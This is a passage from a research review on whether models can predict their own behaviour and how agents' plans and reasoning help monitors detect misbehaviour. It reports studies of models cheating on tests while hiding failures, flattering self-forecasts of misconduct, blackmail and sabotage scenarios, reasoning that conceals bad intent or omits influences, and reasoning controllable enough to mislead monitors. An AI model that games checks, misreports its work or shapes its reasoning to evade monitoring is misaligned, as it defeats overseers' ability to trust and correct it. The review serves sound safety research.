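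Researchers could test whether an agent was right to depart from its plan by rerunning it many times from the moment before the departure, with some runs held to the old plan and others free to switch. If 40 of 100 runs succeed with the old plan and 70 of 100 with the new one, the departure was a good decision, even if the original run failed. They could also replace the latest observation, such as an error message, with an uninformative one. An agent that still departs wasn't responding to the new information. Removing the agent's written reasoning about the error in further runs would show whether that reasoning contributed to the change of plan.

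## Tests of how well models predict their own behaviour

An agent that abandons its plan for a good reason has still predicted its own behaviour wrongly. To test how well models make such predictions, researchers usually ask a model what it would do in some situation, then put it in that situation in a separate conversation. The model can't see its prediction there, so it can't score well by deliberately following it.

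### What a score has to beat

One baseline for self-prediction is to always guess the model's most common behaviour. If a model completes 80% of number sequences with an even number, it can predict "even" every time and be right for 80% of them, without using any information about the particular sequence.

Another baseline is a second model trained on the same records of the first model's behaviour. If the second model predicts that behaviour as well as the first does, the first model's self-predictions may be based entirely on those records. If the first does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for the same kind of comparison, in which both models see the same prompt and output.

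*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used both baselines. The researchers showed a model a prompt and asked about one property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour the option that makes more money. They fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 such questions, using its real answers to determine the correct predictions, and tested it on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on. The models had to predict without a chain of thought.

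Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common behaviour. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 70B, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, predicted GPT-4o with only 36.6% accuracy. When the roles were reversed, Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy despite being the stronger model. More data didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

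The advantage disappeared on harder questions. When Llama predicted whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", it was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5%. For properties of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also failed to predict the length of their own responses, although the example question offers only three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 20" words.

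Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by working out the start of its answer internally and then reading off the property it was asked to predict. That would explain the failures, because a model can't work out a long response in one forward pass. If so, a model announcing a token budget probably has to estimate the length from the kind of problem, since it can't run through the solution first.

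### Whether the training changed the behaviour

Fine-tuning slightly changed a model's behaviour, so Binder and colleagues trained the second model on the first model's behaviour after fine-tuning. This should have given the second model an advantage. To check whether training had simply made the models more predictable, they also resampled the test prompts so that behaviour varied about as much before training as after, and their results held.

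In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no forecasting questions. Where the model's behaviour changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had partly updated its forecasts.

*Strangers to Themselves* measured larger changes. The study fine-tuned four models to state how often they would answer "yes" to a given kind of question, then tested them on 40 new categories. It measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The table gives the correlation between forecasts and behaviour.

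| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The researchers conclude that a trained model's forecasts partly describe how it used to behave, and they name Llama as the clearest case. Their figures support this conclusion better for Qwen, whose forecasts matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's forecasts matched its new behaviour more closely than they matched the records it had learned from. Either Llama adjusted its forecasts to the change in its behaviour, or training moved its behaviour towards its forecasts. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

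Repeating the kind of training in *Looking Inward* raised Llama's accuracy on questions about a single response from 45.8% to 73.6%, but hardly improved its forecasts of how often it would behave in a certain way across many situations. On a test of demographic bias, its self-reports improved, but so did forecasts based only on other models' behaviour, because Llama had become more typical and therefore easier to predict.

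### The dispute over privileged access

A model might predict its own behaviour better than an outside forecaster does only because the forecaster is so different from it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used to start training. They measured which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, and separately asked it which was better English. They compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

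The more alike two models were, the better one's answers fitted the other's probabilities. Comparing a model with itself gave no extra advantage, though with privileged access its answers should have fitted its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. In the grammar test, only unrelated models did significantly worse than the model itself.

This weakens the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama, which come from different companies and differ in many ways. But it isn't conclusive, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and *Looking Inward* found little self-prediction without training. A more direct test would be to train a model very similar to Llama on Llama's behaviour and check whether Llama still predicted itself better.

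Later results also conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how their answers would change if the prompt changed. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even in a model family without reasoning training. But the other models all came from different families, so similarity could explain this result too.

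In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and that they can do so because they have access to their own learned concepts. He calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for reports on a model's current internal state. Such a report must be accurate, change if the state changes, and not rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it.

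Lindsey tested for introspection in this sense by adding the activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a running model and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective setting. A model could have this ability and still predict its token use badly, because the number of tokens it will write isn't part of its current state.

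A model may also describe itself correctly by recalling a stored fact. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model to make choices using randomly assigned preferences, and the model could then report them. Nobody could have guessed the preferences from common sense, but training might have taught the model what they were, so that it could recall them without observing how it was deciding.

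### Forecasts of success

Forecasts of success need separate scores for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well the forecasts rank tasks. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUC. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gives a common measure of calibration, expected calibration error. This measure groups forecasts into ten bands, finds the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of tasks.

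Suppose a model forecasts its success on 30 tasks:

| Tasks | Forecast | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 95% | 8 |
| 10 medium | 90% | 4 |
| 10 hard | 85% | 0 |

The model is overconfident on every kind of task. Its average forecast is 90%, its success rate is 40%, and its calibration error is 0.50. But it ranks the tasks well, with an AUC of 0.87. Its average Brier loss is 0.465, compared with 0.24 for someone who forecasts 40% every time. If a user who had seen the model's record replaced its three forecasts with 80%, 40% and 0%, the loss would fall to 0.13 and the ranking would stay the same.

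Real models show a milder version of this pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better than older ones, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

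The researchers then offered each model a series of nine tasks, which it could accept or decline. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and the tasks were chosen so that it could solve about half. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost everything and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half, and its profits rose. It didn't get better at ranking the tasks by its chance of success, but becoming more cautious was enough to make its existing ranking useful.

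Working on a task didn't reliably improve models' forecasts of their own success. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software bugs to fix and asked them after every tool call whether they would succeed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four models ranked the bugs by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting their fixes than at the first step. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

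Training can improve calibration without teaching a model much about individual tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents in text-based environments reported their confidence at each step. Training cut their average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, compared with a success rate of 5.7% per step. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agents learning that success was rare. A forecaster that always gave the same number would cut its Brier loss from 0.23 to 0.05 by switching from 47.5% to 5.7%, but its AUC would stay at 0.5. Smaller gains in AUC are the evidence that the agents also learned to tell promising runs from hopeless ones.

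### Forecasts of cost and time

A coding agent's token use is hard to forecast partly because it varies so much from run to run. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software bugs. For the same model and bug, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. If two runs use 1 million and 2 million tokens, a forecast of 1.33 million is off by about a third of the actual total for each, and any other forecast would have a larger percentage error for one of them.

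The agents could explore the code before forecasting their token use, but the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated. They predicted the tokens they would write better than the tokens they would read. Reading accounts for most of the cost, because the agent rereads its growing history at every step. Bai and colleagues think such forecasts could still warn a user that a job will be unusually expensive. *TokenCast* (2026) also includes forecasts made during a run, when they can draw on how quickly the agent has used tokens in its calls so far.

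Models also overestimate how long they will take to finish a task. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested four families of models on 68 tasks, and their estimates were four to seven times too long. The models predicted minutes, as if a person were doing the task, when they would finish in seconds. They were also bad at predicting which of two tasks would be quicker when the quicker one sounded harder. GPT-5 was right on only 18% of such pairs, which suggests that it went by how hard the tasks sounded.

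In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) used 222 tasks in coding, research and computer use, and found that newer agents also tend to overestimate how long a task will take them. In a separate test, they told agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long.

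Astra was accurate here because it controlled its timing rather than forecasting it. The agents could check a clock, so they didn't need to know how long the task would take. In 14 of 158 Astra runs the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. An observer who saw only the requested and actual times would have taken these runs as evidence that Astra was good at judging time.

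### Forecasts of misconduct

Developers would most like to know in advance whether a model will deceive or harm someone. *Strangers to Themselves* describes tests of 12 model configurations on nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, exploiting a flawed scoring scheme and blackmail. The researchers asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way in each situation, and separately measured how often it did. The table gives the average correlation between forecasts and behaviour.

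| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the test items | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

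Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and asking other models about themselves worked at least as well. The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. They put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the test items. Frontier models predicted AI behaviour somewhat better in some tests, but showed no clear gain in knowledge of their own tendencies.

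Each correlation is based on only 7 to 33 situations, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. The number of trials per situation also varied. The test of whether models give in to pushback used 20 questions in each of 23 subjects. The blackmail and sabotage test used 24 scenarios with 20 runs each. The test of an airline agent with forbidden actions used eight runs per task. In that test, the models made their forecasts from the opening situation, without seeing how the customer would press them.

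Rare behaviour makes forecasts hard to judge. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano took no harmful action in any of the 24 blackmail and sabotage scenarios, so the researchers left them out of the correlations. A forecast of 0% would have been right for these models, but a model that always denies wrongdoing would give the same forecast. Other models sometimes acted harmfully but still forecast rates near 0% when given the full scenario. Even if a model takes no harmful action in 20 runs of one scenario, its true rate of harmful action could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The models may also have recognised some scenarios as tests and behaved better than they would elsewhere.

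### A forecast the model never states

A model may contain useful information about its chances of success even if it can't put that information into words. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, trained a small added component to read a reasoning model's activations and forecast how likely the model is to reach a correct answer after a given number of further tokens, up to 8,192. They froze the model, so training the forecaster couldn't change how the model reasons. The model never receives the forecast and gets no reward for matching it.

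The system uses the forecast to decide whether more reasoning is worth its cost. If ψ is the forecast chance of success after t more tokens, R is the estimated value of the best answer so far, and λ is the cost per token, then the expected gain is

ψ(1 − R) − λt.

The system stops when no value of t gives a positive gain. Suppose generating another 1,000 tokens carries a penalty of 0.05 and has a 40% chance of success. If the best answer so far has a value of 0.5, continuing gains 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.15. If it has a value of 0.9, continuing loses 0.01, so the system stops.

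On four sets of mathematics problems, this reduced the tokens used by a 4-billion-parameter model by 26% compared with fixed cut-offs, at the same accuracy. The forecasts improved as the reasoning went on, so the early text of a solution, or the activations behind it, contained information that the problem alone did not. The forecasts were sometimes too optimistic, which wasted tokens on hopeless attempts. Zabounidis and colleagues tested only mathematics, and an agent's chance of success may depend more on files and test results it hasn't yet seen.

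### Why a kept announcement is weak evidence of self-knowledge

After training, models can forecast simple properties of a short answer, and they can often rank tasks by their chance of success. They are much worse at estimating how likely success is, how many tokens an agent will use, or how often they will misbehave. A match reward can make announcements accurate without improving any of these forecasts. If a model always announces 600 tokens and then writes 600, its announcements are perfectly accurate, but anyone who guessed 600 every time would be just as accurate. The reward may also favour predictable behaviour, for the reason given in the scoring-rule argument, which would make outside forecasters more accurate too.

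To show that match training taught a model about itself, researchers would have to hide the model's announcements from it while it works, as MAPR does, and measure its behaviour again after training. The model's forecasts would then have to be more accurate than both always guessing the most common behaviour and the forecasts of a very similar model trained on the same records.

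## What a monitor can learn from a plan the model must keep

A plan can help a monitor (a person or program that checks a model's work for misbehaviour) even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. The monitor can read the plan before the model acts and object to a step. Once the model starts, the monitor can compare each action with the plan and look closely at anything the plan didn't mention. If a model announces three edits to the login code and then opens the payroll database, the monitor can easily see the mismatch.

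Both uses depend on the agent usually keeping its plan. Approving a plan is of little use if the agent then does something else, and the agents that Oota and colleagues tested kept between 12% and 68% of their plans. If rewarding agents for matching their plans raised that share, a reviewer's approval would be more useful.

In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a set of AI judges that uses plans in this way. Each of the seven judges scores one aspect of an agent's run, such as whether the plan was good, whether the actions followed it, or whether the agent used its tools correctly. The researchers tested them on 59 runs by research agents, in which people had marked 281 errors. Together the judges found 95% of the errors and identified where 86% occurred. A single general-purpose judge found at most 55%.

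These figures cover all seven judges, so they don't show how much the comparison with the plan contributed. The errors were failures such as invented facts and drifting from the goal, which differ from deliberate misbehaviour. For two other agents, the researchers couldn't use the plan judges because the logs contained no explicit plan.

### How much a departure reveals

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent misbehaves in one run out of 100. It departs from its plan in 60% of the misbehaving runs and 20% of the ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a run with a departure is a misbehaving one is

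(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.03.

A departure therefore triples the probability that the model is misbehaving, but in 97% of the runs that a monitor flags for a departure, it is not. The table compares this case with two possible effects of training. The counts are for 10,000 runs, and the model misbehaves in 100 of them.

| Departure rate: misbehaving, ordinary | Runs flagged | Misbehaving runs among them | Chance of misbehaviour after a departure |
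|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20% (before training) | 2,040 | 60 | 3% |
| 60%, 2% | 258 | 60 | 23% |
| 2%, 2% | 200 | 2 | 1% |

If training removes only ordinary departures, the monitor catches as many misbehaving runs as before while checking an eighth as many runs in total. If training lowers the departure rate to 2% in both misbehaving and other runs, a departure is no longer evidence of misbehavior. The agent keeps its plan in about 97% of runs in the first case and 98% in the second, so it is almost impossible to tell which has happened from the adherence rate alone.

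The example keeps the amount of misbehaviour fixed, but a match reward might reduce it. The model might learn to carry out the harmless plans it writes, which would be an improvement. It might also start to include the misbehaviour in its plan, where a reviewer could object to it. More worryingly, it might go on misbehaving while the visible mismatch disappears. The match reward would be the same in all three cases.

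Ordinary departures from a plan have several causes, and developers can address some of these without rewarding the model for keeping to its plan. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies systems in which one model plans and another acts, and the two often disagree about the state of the environment. When the researchers gave a pair of OpenAI models the correct facts, mismatches between planner and actor fell from 61.9% to 7.3%, and task success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. A deployed agent wouldn't normally have these facts, which came from the environment itself. The researchers therefore propose a system that compares the two models' beliefs at each handover and asks them to resolve any contradictions.

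Correcting misunderstandings in this way gives a misbehaving agent no new reason to keep to its plan. It should therefore bring a monitor closer to the situation in the second row of the table, although the experiment measured mismatches and task success and did not test how well a monitor detects misbehaviour.

### Reasoning that bends towards what training rewarded

A monitor can also read the reasoning between the plan and the actions, but training can shape that text too. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what a model writes when its training and its instructions conflict. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, into a habit such as always recommending the safer of two options. Then they gave it written principles that called for the opposite.

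As training went on, the model disregarded the principles more often and argued that they supported the behavior it had learned. In one example, the principles told it to recommend the option with the highest potential payoff. It chose the guaranteed option instead and explained that the certainty of getting something was the highest payoff. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning. They found it in all five of their settings, including one where they trained the model to take risks and then asked for caution.

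A small monitoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how genuine the reasoning of the model being trained was. It detected the trend, giving lower ratings as that model disobeyed more, but the researchers found it hard to set the right sensitivity. With an earlier prompt, the monitor missed 20% of the motivated reasoning, and the researchers needed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify it. With the final prompt, the monitor seems to have raised many false alarms. Early in one training run, the model being trained still followed the principles almost 60% of the time, but the monitor rated only 45% of its reasoning as mostly genuine.

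In a few cases, the reasoning led the monitor to judge a wrong answer correct, although it marked the same answer wrong when it saw the answer alone.

These models didn't announce plans, so the study applies to plans only by analogy. The analogy is closer in four of the five settings, where the prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before asking it to work through the principles. Asking for the answer first produced more motivated reasoning than asking the model only to work through the principles. A model with a strong habit of keeping plans might similarly interpret a warning sign as support for its plan, and a monitor would then read a fluent argument for continuing.

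### When the reward grades the reasoning

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported experiments that penalised a model during training for visible signs of bad intent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that such training can teach a model to keep the undesirable behaviour while making it harder to see in the reasoning.

A match reward doesn't target bad intent, so this result also extends to plans only by analogy. The danger is greatest if the reward compares the plan with the reasoning. The model may then lose reward for writing a paragraph that questions the plan, even though a monitor would particularly want to read that paragraph. Qian and colleagues provide the best direct evidence about plans. When they rewarded overlap between the plan and the reasoning, their model copied the plan into its reasoning, and a monitor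 would learn nothing new from the copied text.

The amount of grading probably matters. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can work out what a model did or why. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid such grading. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, largely agrees. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A match reward based on the reasoning would be deliberate and might apply throughout training, so the accidental cases offer limited reassurance.

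A model's reasoning can also become less revealing when training rewards only its outputs. Anwar and colleagues cite work that found this effect, including on tasks outside the training.

### How much current models reveal

In October 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on both. The researchers say the measures assess what models reveal by default and don't replace tests with models that try to evade monitoring.

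OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a decline since then. In its tests, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer, which theorem it used, or whether it cheated on a programming task. In its basic form, the score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

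Monitors that saw only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. The difference shrank when Astra's reasoning was longer. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but monitors that saw both reasoning and actions still generally did worse on Astra.

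The model's behaviour seems to have improved over the same period. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. A model can therefore behave better while becoming harder to monitor. But a fall in flags is less reassuring when the model is also harder to monitor, just as a fall in departures is ambiguous in the Bayesian example.

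Reasoning can also omit an influence when the model couldn't have answered without reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult tasks such as medical diagnosis. They compared how often a model gave a particular answer with and without one piece of information, such as the patient's sex. If those rates are p₁ and p₀, then the information influenced at least this share of the answers given when it was present:

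(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

For example, if a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct diagnoses. To rule out post-hoc reasoning, the researchers looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a chain of thought. Among the correct diagnoses in these cases, sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

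There may be good medical reasons to consider a patient's sex, so this isn't misbehaviour. But the result shows that a chain of thought can be incomplete even when the model relies heavily on it. By analogy, an agent could need its reasoning to carry out a plan and still have chosen the plan for a reason it never writes down.

### How far models can control their reasoning

Researchers also measure controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought, such as reasoning in lowercase letters or ending each sentence with a certain word. Poor results were reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to shape it to mislead a monitor, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026). But METR also found that training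 can reduce this limitation. After a small amount of training on such instructions, the four models it tested followed new kinds of instruction 8.8% of the time on average, up from 2.9%.

That reassurance is now much weaker for the most capable models. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In its own test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't cause the rise by grading Astra's reasoning directly. Controllability grew during reinforcement learning, along with the model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning.

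The more a model can do without written reasoning, the less a monitor can assume that the text after a plan helped to produce the action. AISI estimated that Astra can solve competition mathematics problems that would take a human about 31 minutes in a single forward pass, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it warns that the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

Models with more control over their reasoning may be easier or harder to monitor, depending on the kind of control. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models. In one test, a monitor had to identify the theorems a model had used to solve physics problems. Models that were better at adding material to their reasoning or changing its style were easier to monitor, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at leaving material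 out were harder to monitor, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.55. Other tests gave weak or mixed results, and the researchers consider 12 models too few to do more than describe the pattern.

None of these evaluations involved a match reward. By analogy, a model that can easily write its reasoning as instructed should also easily learn to write reasoning that agrees with its plan. An observer should therefore give less weight to such agreement in Astra than in GPT-5.5.

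### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Anwar and colleagues reward a chain of thought for helping to predict the output that follows it, without using a monitor in the reward. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt. For each attempt, the researchers calculate

[log P(output given its own reasoning) − log average P(output given each attempt's reasoning)] / output length.

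Suppose a model makes four attempts, and the output of one has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.1 given the reasoning from each of the other three. The four probabilities average 0.275, and the natural logarithm of 0.8 is 1.07 higher than that of 0.275. If the output has a probability of 0.8 whichever reasoning comes before it, the difference is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help a reader predict the output. A second part of the method discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, so that the words keep their ordinary meaning.

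The researchers tried this on a small model trained to pass the programming tests it could see while hiding its failures on other tests. After the new training, the share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Cheating fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%.

They found that when users made harmful requests, models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they would comply and then gave a safe answer, which misled the monitor. After training, fewer of these unfulfilled plans appeared, and the monitor predicted the answers better. This resembles the second row of the Bayesian table, because the mismatches that disappeared came from runs that ended safely. The plans became better evidence of what the model would do, even though the reasoning had no more measurable influence on the answers to these requests than before.

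A match reward, by contrast, depends only on whether the output agrees with the plan. A model that announces the same plan and carries it out the same way every time gets the full match reward. It gets nothing under Anwar and colleagues' reward, because its reasoning doesn't help distinguish one output from another. Their experiments covered single responses, and they note that long agent runs would take many more resources to score.

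### Design choices and their costs

A developer who wants both useful plans and effective monitoring can score forecasts separately from execution, as Kim and colleagues did in mathematics with MAPR. The model then has no reason to change its work to match a wrong forecast. The method needs repeated attempts at each task, which is practical for a mathematics problem but takes far more computation for an agent that works for hours. The agent also can't use a plan as a guide if the system hides it. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy, but didn't test whether the forecasts help anyone detect misbehaviour.

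Another option is to let the agent revise its plan if it records the change and the reason before acting. Jia and colleagues' judges work similarly, comparing actions with both the original and revised plans and checking whether the new plan deals with whatever prompted the change. The researchers tested this as part of a system for finding errors, but did not test whether it finds deliberate misbehaviour.

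In the Bayesian example, recording revisions could make an unrecorded departure stronger evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose the agent records and justifies three quarters of its departures in ordinary runs, but none in misbehaving runs. Unrecorded departures then occur in 5% of ordinary runs and 60% of misbehaving ones. The probability of misbehaviour is about 11% after an unrecorded departure, compared with 3% after any departure. If the agent records the same share in both kinds of run, the probability stays at 3%.

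Someone has to read the revisions, and a user who approved the original plan hasn't approved the new one. Frequent revisions also make agreement between plan and action less informative, because an agent that updates its plan before every action will almost always follow it, much as Wang's poker agents almost always made the move they had just named.

The developer can also limit the match reward to claims that a program can check, such as "I'll run all the tests before I finish". Rewards of roughly this kind, such as Alpamayo-R1's, have increased agreement between plans and actions in driving models, but the experiments didn't test whether they help a monitor. Such rewards may encourage a model to promise things that are easy to check instead of things that matter. For some promises, such as editing only one folder, the developer doesn't need a reward because software can block any violation.

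Whatever the reward, a monitor should compare the plan with both the model's reasoning and its actions. Qian and colleagues' model raised its match score by copying text. Copying would have worked less well if the score had compared the plan with the model's searches. In OpenAI's simulated sabotage tasks, which didn't test plans, monitors that could see Astra's actions did significantly better than those that saw only its reasoning. But a monitor often can't tell an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance from actions alone, so the reasoning is still useful. Monitoring actions takes extra computation because a second model has to read everything the agent does.

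The most cautious choice is to measure agreement between plans and actions without rewarding it. A monitor can then still learn whatever it could before from departures, and the developer can improve adherence by correcting misunderstandings or reminding the agent of its plan. The agent will probably break more plans than it would if it were rewarded for keeping them, which makes approving plans in advance less useful. The measurement can also become a weak reward if the developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the highest agreement.

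Researchers have tested agreement between plans and actions as a measurement and as a reward, but none of the studies described here compares how well monitors detect misbehaviour under each. Such a comparison would need runs in which the researchers already know whether the agent misbehaved, so that they can count departures from the plan separately in runs with and without misbehaviour.
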